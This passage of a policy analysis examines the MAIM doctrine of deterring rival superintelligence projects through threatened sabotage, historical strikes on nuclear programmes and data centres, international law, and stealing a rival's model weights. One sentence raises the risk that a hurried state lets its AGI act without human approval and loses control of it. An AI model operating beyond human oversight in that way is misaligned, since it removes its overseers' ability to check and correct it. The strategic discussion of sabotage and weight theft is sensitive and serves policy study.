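How much a late report matters depends on which projection is right. In the scenario, the agency reported the rival's system six weeks after it began running. That leaves ministers more than ten months if the step from automated research to superintelligence takes a year, but if it takes four weeks, the report arrives two weeks too late. The argument that every policy suffers from bad intelligence is only partly convincing. A government that has publicly promised to sabotage a project at a certain point will find it harder to wait for a second opinion, because waiting makes the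 promise look empty.

### Where is the red line?

Critics say MAIM lacks a clear red line, meaning an act that a state says or implies would trigger a response. Everybody can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, but the share of research done by AI rises gradually. Delaney notes that a leading country could add chips and enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

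Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research is a red line, and that threats can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no country seems eager to test the threshold. States can clarify their positions through regular talks, and if talks fail, mild sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would mean too little as a threshold to influence anyone.

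They are right that a red line needn't be exact. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an exact line can even help an opponent by showing how close it can safely go. Leaders also dislike binding themselves in advance, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

But the comparison with infrastructure is imperfect, because everyone can see a blackout, while the pace of automated research is hard to measure even from inside the company doing it. Even METR could give only a wide range for Anthropic, and a foreign agency would know much less. A more practical red line would be something outsiders can check, such as starting a very large training run at a site that refuses inspection. This rule would sometimes catch harmless projects, but both sides could tell when someone had broken it.

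### Why stop, if sabotage costs no more?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that giving up a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged. The state loses the project either way, so it may as well try. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would hurt enough to deter a determined rival.

A small calculation shows why the objection is serious. Let *V* be what success is worth to the racing state, *c* the extra cost of being sabotaged compared with stopping voluntarily, and *p* the chance that sabotage works. If stopping is worth 0, racing pays whenever

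(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *c*, which means *p* < *V* ÷ (*V* + *c*)

If sabotage adds no cost, *c* is 0 and racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. With *V* at 100 and *c* at 10, sabotage has to work at least 91% of the time to deter a rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but think threatening sabotage would still be useful. A racing state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it also rejected inspections and talks, others would have better evidence that it was hostile. Their most useful suggestion is to threaten sabotage only against the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, which gives the rival a reason to choose safer ones.

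Suppose slower development under inspection is worth 30 to the rival, and nobody sabotages it. Racing now pays only if

100 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* > 30, which means *p* < 64%

A 70% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter a rival that has an acceptable alternative, but not one whose only alternative is to stop. Leaving the rival an acceptable option strengthens deterrence more here than making the sabotage somewhat more reliable.

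With the same numbers, the threat can also fail completely. If the rival believes that holding back would let the other side win, and values that outcome at −50, it will prefer even certain sabotage, at −10. The side making the threat therefore also has to promise limits on its own AI. Delaney similarly argues that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate, but that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits in return for an American slowdown.

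### Could the threat itself start a war?

The three RAND researchers call a threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They expect governments to accept the argument in time, as governments came to accept mutual nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also warn that without a known series of milder steps, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might see no option except war.

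A preventive attack uses force to stop a danger that may arise later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to one that is about to happen. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. Whether sabotage counts as self-defence would depend partly on how close the danger was, which outsiders find hardest to see. The victim would also call its retaliation self-defence.

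Another objection, from an earlier essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is that nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and on reliable retaliation, and sabotage of AI offers neither. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because a project's leaders can fear disruption without knowing who will cause it. This is correct as an account of denial, since a sabotaged training run is ruined whoever sabotaged it.

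Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. However, they also want early sabotage to warn the rival, and secret sabotage does this poorly. A laboratory that blames a software bug learns nothing about a foreign government's red line, and one that suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country. Covert acts can delay a project at fairly low risk, but a government that wants to influence the rival's next decision has to admit responsibility, at least privately, and then risks the retaliation that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

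### What Delaney's estimate implies

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has tried to put a number on the whole argument. The estimate supposes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur, and it depends on three claims:

- China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70%). This would mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power.
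- If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
- If both of these happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

The chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%

Chinese intelligence can follow American laboratories closely, which supports the 70% figure. But many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will produce superintelligence, and China's nuclear weapons might protect it even if they did. China might attack because it fears that a dominant United States would overthrow its government, or hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to catch up by copying. American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. But American officials may think China is bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and hawks may treat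 any compromise as surrender.

The table shows how the result changes when one claim becomes 20 percentage points less or more likely.

| Claim changed | Result if 20 points lower | Result if 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| China expects disempowerment (70%) | 18% | 32% |
| China attacks and causes a long delay (60%) | 17% | 34% |
| The United States backs down (60%) | 17% | 34% |
| All three | 8% | 58% |

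No single change of this size makes the outcome more likely than not. Someone moderately more optimistic about all three claims gets 58%, and someone moderately more pessimistic gets 8%, so readers can accept the reasoning and still reach very different forecasts.

The same figures also give the chance of a dangerous failure, in which China sabotages and the United States refuses to back down. That chance is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%, compared with 25% for an American retreat. Not all of these confrontations would become wars, but a government considering the doctrine should consider both figures.

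The three claims affect one another. Delaney recognises that China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to give way. The calculation also leaves out cases where the threat works without an attack. If American leaders foresaw the sabotage and never began the race, the threat would have succeeded completely, but the second claim would be false. The 25% is therefore a better estimate of the chance that sabotage would force a retreat than of the chance that fear of sabotage would prevent a race.

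### Would states attack, and would the threat last?

Rendall and colleagues doubted in October 2026 that states would carry out such attacks. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage to stop a large AI programme. Missiles might stop one, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research.

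Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by pointing out that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, whether or not they believe in superintelligence. That makes the lower steps of the ladder quite plausible. The doubts are much stronger for missile strikes, which require a decision by political leaders. Rendall and colleagues allow for exceptions. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A war over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, could also remove the usual restraint.

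In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) mainly worry about whether this kind of deterrence would be stable. They expect sabotage to slow AI progress for a while without stopping it. Better algorithms and chips will keep shrinking the data centre that a dangerous project needs, until destroying the big ones no longer helps. Laboratories will also improve their security and may use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair their own weaknesses. If spies and hackers can no longer get in, the threat depends entirely on missiles. A government might then fire at the wrong building because its rival has begun hiding the real project.

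They also point out that MAIM can't work until the major powers believe in it. A government that has never taken the doctrine seriously won't expect an attack when it begins automating its research, and may read the attack as unprovoked aggression. Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because an unrestricted race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they can't say which risk is greater. They think deterrence is most worth considering when a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looks close and nothing else can prevent it. Both also co-wrote the paper with Rendall, so the two papers are less independent than they look.

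### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller asks how a country could dissuade others from attacking its AI projects. This question matters to the responders too, because a state that already has AGI may attack those behind it to preserve its lead. The laboratory that is five months behind in the scenario could become a target as soon as it looks likely to catch up.

The responders could protect the laboratory so well that an attack seemed unlikely to succeed. They could conceal important work, guard staff as well as computers, and keep spare capacity in allied countries. But they would have to pay for this in advance, and an attacker could target any remaining weak point. Heavy security might also slow the research it was meant to protect. Mueller puts attacks on the enemy's means of attack in the same category, and warns that these could start a major war.

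The responders could instead threaten retaliation. This may cost less, because it uses armed forces they already have. An equal response, one damaged data centre for another, might not deter a state that was losing the race. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr compare such a state to a chess player who gladly trades a rook for the opponent's queen. A threat of harsher retaliation would deter more if the attacker believed it. A nuclear threat is believable as a response to a devastating attack on a whole country, but not to a small, deniable act of sabotage.

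Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive than an attack. The responders could share some technology, open parts of their programme to inspection or offer trade that continues only while the other side behaves well. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that a suspicious government will notice whatever confirms its suspicions.

A country can combine these approaches, but it can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable in order to reassure its rivals. Some measures avoid this conflict, such as getting better at tracing attacks, which supports every approach, and keeping spare data centres, which don't threaten anybody. Mueller also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, because a frightened rival may believe it, though companies that need investors have a reason to exaggerate.

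RAND researchers have since developed the idea of resilience into an alternative to MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to survive disruption. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with resilience and restraint by both sides. Resilience suits responders who are behind because it helps them whichever country turns out to be hostile. But a hostile AGI holder can use the same methods to survive sabotage, and the more it succeeds, the less MAIM can deter it.

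### What is left once the holder has AGI

Responders can still threaten a rival that already has AGI, either by threatening to delay a more powerful successor or by threatening to punish particular uses of the current system. In the scenario, the successor is due in two months, and the best home laboratory will match the rival's current system in five. If sabotage delayed the successor by three months, the responders would get their own AGI at about the same time as the rival got the successor, instead of facing it for three months without AGI.

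Whether a threat works depends as much on what it demands as on what it threatens. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, distinguished between deterring an act and compelling someone to undo it, and thought the second was usually harder. To surrender the AGI, the rival's leaders would have to give up their greatest asset in public. If the threat only warned them not to plant malicious code in foreign power grids, they could comply by doing nothing and deny that they had ever planned to do it.

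The following invented numbers apply Delaney's method to this situation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that responders see the holder as a grave threat, because its system is already working. The holder can use AGI to protect itself, so the chance that responders can cause a long delay falls to 40%. Its leaders are reluctant to give up something they already have, so the chance that they back down is 30%. The threat then forces a retreat in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 11% of cases, and produces a confrontation without a retreat in about 25%, more than twice as often. Responders could improve the odds by asking for less, since the holder is more likely to accept an inspection than to shut down its programme.

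The doctrine is mainly useful against states. A host government can usually shut down a company with much less risk, and a faction planning a coup may expect foreign sabotage to strengthen its appeal at home. Criminals and terrorists can move a stolen model to another rented server.

In the scenario, ministers could privately tell the rival that it would cross a red line by putting malicious code in their power grid or by starting the successor's main training run without inspectors. They should strengthen the grid before giving this warning, and pair it with a promise to limit their own training in the same way. If each step of escalation takes about three weeks to carry out, assess and discuss with the rival, there is time for only two or three in the two months before the successor is due. Ministers therefore have to decide before the first warning whether they would ever go as far as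 an armed attack. If they wouldn't, they should threaten only the sabotage they are prepared to carry out.

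## Attacking data centres: what past strikes and sabotage achieved

Iran hit several commercial data centres with drones in March 2026, in what seems to have been the first deliberate wartime attack on such sites. Ministers deciding whether they would ever bomb a rival's data centres can also draw on the longer record of attacks on nuclear programmes, where governments have had years to see what the targets did next.

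### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began a new air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. AWS rents computing to banks, governments and companies. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports AWS's account that the drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that the water used to put out the fires did further damage.

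AWS underestimated how long repairs would take. It first expected to restore connections within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day, as 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports. By 30 April its estimate for the Emirates was several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored in only one of its three separate Emirates zones. The Bahrain operation was still effectively offline. AWS said it was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no completion date.

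The AWS buildings were out of action for more than six months, but most customers recovered much sooner, and many services were down only briefly. The business news service EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were running again while AWS was still assessing the damage, as services moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. The app and contact centre of the bank ADCB were still down at that point. AWS said that by September most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

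Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Iranian news agency Fars gave a slightly different reason for the Bahrain strike, saying it was meant to find out what the centres did for the enemy's forces. RUSI thinks Iran very probably meant to hit the sites in the Emirates but is unlikely to have known whether they did any military work. It suggests three overlapping motives: to make Gulf states and American companies suffer for the war, to probe or disrupt military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war's effects.

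Iranian state media threatened many American technology companies on 31 March, and another drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* also describes a missile strike on 11 March against a Tehran data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile, though the evidence is a single report in The Jerusalem Post.

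### Did the drones achieve anything?

Iran disrupted daily life for a few days, which may have been its aim, but it probably did little military damage. Researchers quoted by Georgia Tech say the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the country or on its own bases unless it gives special permission, and they knew of no such permission for the Gulf.

Analysts disagree most about whether the strikes frightened investors. Soliman (2026) argued in May, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, that the strikes had failed, because the Gulf still had cheap energy, long-term government money and a good position for serving users in South Asia and East Africa. The investment company Brookfield had confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar, and the Emirati ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down"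 on American technology. Soliman also credits the region's air defences. Only 253 of the 5,208 drones Iran had launched by 6 May got through.

Soliman wrote this four months before AWS announced that some data was permanently lost. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the long closure as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the Emirates were considering underground sites. The Emirati government seems to still want data centres but expect to pay more to protect them. The interception rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because about one drone in 20 got through and a handful of hits closed Amazon's buildings for months.

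### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. It had not yet started operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel's government said Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium for bombs.

Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, and it still had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991. Supporters of the strike therefore say it delayed an Iraqi bomb by up to ten years. But Saddam Hussein responded with a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter wrote in 2005 that Iraq's nuclear workforce grew from about 400 people to about 7,000 after the attack. Foreign agencies missed much of this work, and inspectors discovered the programme's full size only after the war.

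Historians generally accept that the strike destroyed the reactor and that the secret programme grew afterwards, but they disagree about what Iraq would have done without the strike. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources and interviewed former scientists, argued in 2011 that Saddam had not firmly committed himself to building a bomb before the attack, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making one while inspectors and French staff were present. If so, the strike may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Others reply that a dictator with a working reactor could have expelled the inspectors at any time. Neither view can be tested, but war and intrusive inspections ended the Iraqi programme, not the 1981 strike.

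### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then at Natanz. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in 2013, thought the delay was close to zero, because international inspectors' figures showed that Iran went on producing more enriched uranium throughout the period. Centrifuges of that type also often broke without sabotage, so it is hard to say how many failures Stuxnet caused.

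Iran replaced the broken machines and improved its own ability to hack. American officials blamed it for a series of cyberattacks on American banks and for an August 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Stuxnet had also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz, but did little harm to them.

The operation avoided the deaths and war that bombing could have caused. But the highest estimate of the delay is two years, and the sabotage stopped being secret once somebody found the software. A holder of AGI could put far more effort into searching its systems for sabotage than Iran could in 2010.

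### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Davenport (2025) reports in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* that early intelligence assessments and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, suggested the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme.

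The second war changed that estimate little. In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported that American intelligence still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a nuclear weapon, as it had the summer before. The new campaign had concentrated on conventional forces, though Israel had hit several important nuclear facilities.

The Institute for Science and International Security thought the attacks had achieved more. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) summarises the institute's finding that they had wrecked facilities and killed people needed to turn uranium into a working bomb. Both assessments could be right. Iran may have lost much of its capacity to build weapons and still have enough material and expertise to make a few quickly if its leaders decided to try.

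That depends heavily on the uranium. Before the June 2025 attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 kilograms at Fordo and the rest at Natanz. Iran keeps most of it in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranian personnel can still reach the Isfahan store through a narrow opening.

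Inspectors can't check any of this. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's September report dates its estimate of the uranium stockpile to 13 June 2025 and says the agency can no longer establish how much there is or where. i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reports that on 13 November the agency told its members it didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Iran has since kept them out of every nuclear site that the strikes hit.

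Diplomatic pressure has not reopened the sites. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that China and Russia can veto any sanctions.

Iranian politicians have talked more openly about building a bomb. After American strikes in July, a senior member of parliament said that another attack could lead Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to make nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if U.S. attacks*, 2026). By 20 September lawmakers had submitted a bill to leave the treaty (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026), and they were still debating the issue in November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift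 in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Parliament does not control Iran's nuclear policy, so these speeches are weak evidence of a decision. But Bunn, in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, expects the war to leave a weaker government that is more determined to get a bomb. American analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026).

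Most analysts agree that the attacks delayed the programme but did not end it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* argues that even a full-scale air war can't destroy the programme without ground troops. Analysts mainly disagree about how long the delay is, and that dispute will continue until inspectors return.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Large data centres are easier targets than most of Iran's nuclear sites. Iran dug tunnels for its uranium, while large data centres are hard to hide and fairly fragile. Commercial ones have guards and fences but no air defences of their own. The rival in the scenario has put 100,000 chips in two buildings that satellites can see.

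But the holder would lose less of its programme than Iran did. The table compares the two; the last column is a judgement.

| Part of the programme | What happened in Iraq and Iran | What a state holding AGI would probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites | Bombs destroyed or badly damaged them | Other data centres, including commercial ones |
| Specialised equipment | Iraq lost its reactor; Iran lost many centrifuges | Chips elsewhere in the country |
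| Essential material | Most of Iran's enriched uranium probably survived | The model weights, if it had made even one copy |
| Know-how | Attackers killed some scientists; others carried on | Its staff and code, and an AGI that can do expert work |

A holder can copy its AGI's weights, whereas Iran can't copy its uranium. The holder also depends less on particular people. Killing a physicist removes knowledge that may take years to replace, but a surviving copy of an AGI can still do an expert programmer's work the day after an attack.

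The holder's recovery time would therefore depend mostly on how fast it could move to other chips. Careem's recovery is a better guide to this than the state of Amazon's buildings. Suppose the responders destroy both data centres, and the rival government seizes 100,000 of the million chips that companies own elsewhere in the country. If the move takes three weeks, the successor system due in two months arrives about three weeks late. The responders need a three-month delay to get their own AGI before the successor arrives. To achieve that, they might have to attack commercial data centres across the country, which would also disrupt the banks and hospitals that use them.

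A strike could do more against a holder with few spare chips, such as a small state or a company that its own government won't help. Some holders will also be careless about backups. The AWS customers who permanently lost data had stored it in only one zone, and a laboratory that kept its weights in one building to prevent theft could lose them in the same way. But a responder couldn't count on destroying every copy, or easily confirm afterwards that it had.

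Even a strike before training finishes may destroy only a few days of work, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from any copy stored elsewhere. Once the hostile party has AGI, a strike can slow it down but is very unlikely to remove the capability.

### When the law allows an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act when an attack is clearly about to happen. They often cite what Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 about a British raid on the steamer *Caroline*: the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

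A preventive attack fails that test because the danger is still distant. Most international lawyers consider such attacks unlawful, largely because any government could use the same excuse to attack any rival that was growing stronger. A panel advising the UN secretary-general concluded in 2004 that a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take that evidence to the Security Council. The Council, including the United States, had unanimously condemned the Osirak strike in 1981. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* makes a similar distinction, saying Iran posed "an urgent risk, but not an imminent threat" before June 2025. In March 2025, American intelligence had assessed that Iran was not building a weapon.

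Some governments want a looser rule. The United States argued in its 2002 security strategy that the idea of an imminent threat had to change, because terrorists and hostile states could attack with hidden weapons and little warning. A responder could make the same argument about an AGI that can attack a power grid in minutes. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it would also justify striking every leading AI laboratory, including the responder's own.

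In the scenario, searching foreign power grids for flaws looks like espionage, which is not an armed attack. If the rival caused a blackout that killed people, the responders would have a much stronger case for using force, but only force necessary and proportionate to stop the attack. Using malicious software doesn't avoid these legal limits. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of cyber conflict by legal experts, classed Stuxnet as a use of force but recorded disagreement about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack. MIRI's draft treaty would allow action against projects that break its ban, but it couldn't bind countries that hadn't joined, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict.

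A separate body of law limits what armies may attack once fighting starts, whichever side began it. They may attack an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that an army runs for itself usually meets both conditions, but one that serves only civilians does not.

Many data centres do both military and civilian work. RUSI points out that Ukraine runs a battlefield management system on a commercial cloud, and that AWS hosts Maven, an American military system. Using a building for war can make it a lawful target, but the attacker still has to take precautions and compare the expected military gain with the expected harm to civilians. That harm includes deaths caused when a hospital loses its records or an ambulance service loses its dispatch system. RUSI adds that attackers can seldom tell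 whose work a cloud site is doing, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers and can move work between sites. An attacker might therefore destroy a building after the military work has moved elsewhere.

This makes the two laboratory sites in the scenario easier to justify as targets than the commercial data centres the rival would use next. The first strike might comply with the laws of war and still be illegal under the UN Charter. Each later strike would probably harm more civilians for a smaller military gain.

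### If the target has nuclear weapons

Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in 2025 had nuclear weapons, so these cases understate the danger of attacking a state that has them. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. Although the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

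Nuclear powers don't always respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025 but stopped fighting after four days. Ukrainian drones destroyed several Russian nuclear-capable bombers that June, and Russia retaliated with conventional weapons. A limited strike on two data centres might also end without nuclear use, especially if the attacker immediately said it planned no further attacks.

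The rival might not believe that. If its military command also used those data centres, the strike could look like the start of an attempt to disable its nuclear forces. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on important sites if the damage would prevent its nuclear forces from responding. The rival's leaders would have to judge the attacker's intentions within hours, perhaps with some of their communications down.

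Repeated attacks increase the danger, and the experience in Iran suggests that responders would soon want to repeat them. Suppose each strike has a 5% chance of starting a wider war, independently of the others. After five strikes, the chance of at least one such war is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

The true risk could grow faster because each strike makes the next promise of restraint harder to believe, or more slowly if both sides learn where the limits are. The war with Iran gives little reason to expect such learning. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the fighting on 18 June 2026, but within three weeks American forces were bombing Iran again and Iran was attacking US military targets in Bahrain and Kuwait.

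### Why the holder might use the system at once

Iran could not retaliate with its uranium without first enriching it further and building a bomb. An AGI is already working, so its owner could turn it against the attackers within minutes. The rival in the scenario may have held back from exploiting any flaws it has found in foreign power grids because it wanted trade and feared retaliation, but bombing its laboratory would remove much of its reason to hold back.

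Preparing an attack is dangerous even before it starts. If the rival sees aircraft moving or intercepts a planning message, it has to either use its AGI at full strength now or risk losing most of its computing. It might launch every cyberattack it has prepared, or strike the responders' data centres first. Leaders in a hurry could also let the AGI do more without human approval, which raises the chance that they lose control of it.

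Some reactions to an attack would do harm long after the crisis. The rival could send copies of the weights to allies so that the system survived, or publish them out of revenge, which would give criminals and terrorists the system too. Bombing would probably also end any inspections, as it did in Iran, and the responders would then have to guess how many copies existed and where.

Responders can reduce these risks but not remove them. They should repair the weaknesses in their own grid, prepare hospitals to work offline and protect their own laboratory before they begin visible military preparations. If they do attack, they should immediately tell the rival what they have hit, what would make them stop and what it could still lose by retaliating. These preparations could take weeks, and the rival might notice them. Ministers would therefore spend most of the two months before the successor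 arrives choosing between striking before they were ready and making preparations that might provoke the attack they feared.

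## Seizing or copying the hostile party's system

A government could try to take a rival's AGI instead of bombing it. "Seizing" a system can mean a lawful takeover by the holder's own government, physical capture of the site where it runs, or copying its weights. If spies copy the weights, the holder still has the system but no longer has a monopoly on it.

| Act | What the responders gain | What the holder loses | Where it is realistic |
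|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful takeover | The system, its chips and probably many of its staff | Everything except copies hidden or sent abroad | A company, or a faction that doesn't yet control the police and courts |
| Physical capture | Whatever is on the site, unless the guards destroy it first | The chips on that site, but not copies elsewhere | A criminal group's servers; a state's data centres only during an invasion |
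| Copying the weights | A model as capable as the original | Only its monopoly | Any holder with weak enough security |

Capturing the rival's two data centres would take an army. A server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so the laboratory's 100,000 chips weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes with their servers. Raiders might carry off some disks, but the guards could erase the keys that decrypt the weights as soon as they heard shooting. The closest precedent is the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies into Germany in 1945. Because Germany was already collapsing, the team was able to dismantle an experimental reactor at Haigerloch and detain leading nuclear scientists.

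Unlike most other responses, copying the system becomes more useful once the hostile party has AGI, because before then spies can steal only research, code and partly trained models.

### Eliot's case for theft

Forbes AI columnist Lance Eliot argued in 2025 that stealing AGI could be justifiable if an evildoer had it first. His argument depends on three claims: the evildoer would do great harm if it alone had AGI, a better party with the same system could prevent much of that harm, and preventing it matters more than the wrong of stealing. Governments already steal military secrets for much weaker reasons, so few ministers would reject the theft on ethical grounds.

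The responders should worry more about whether a copy would prevent the harm. Theft gives them the system, but the hostile party keeps its own copy, its chips and its plans. If a rival wants to black out foreign cities, the responders can use their copy to find and repair flaws in their own grid. If a terrorist group is about to release a pathogen, a copy might help design a vaccine, but it won't stop the release. Theft clearly helps most when the danger comes from one party being the only owner, though whether the world is safer with several owners is a wider question.

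Theft also has to be better than waiting to build an AGI. If spies could copy the rival's system and engineers could get it running within six weeks, the responders would have AGI about three and a half months sooner than by building their own. But the rival's next system is due in two months, so the copy would match the rival's best for only about two weeks. Repeated thefts would limit the rival's lead without closing it, but the responders would still be better off with an older AGI than with none when the next system arrives.

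Anyone who thinks someone else is the evildoer can also use Eliot's argument. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the American atomic bomb project, began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union in 1944. He explained decades later that he had thought an American monopoly would be dangerous.

### What the Soviet Union gained from its spies

Klaus Fuchs was the most important of the atomic spies. He was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, and he joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945, the month before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Hall had separately reported on the same design, so Moscow could compare the two accounts. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

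A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that spies had sped up the Soviet bomb programme by at least 18 months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought its scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information. The historian Alex Wellerstein puts more weight on the Soviet shortage of uranium, which stolen designs could not fix.

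Even with the design, the Soviet Union needed another four years to test a bomb. It had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, also suspected the stolen material might be disinformation and had Soviet scientists check it.

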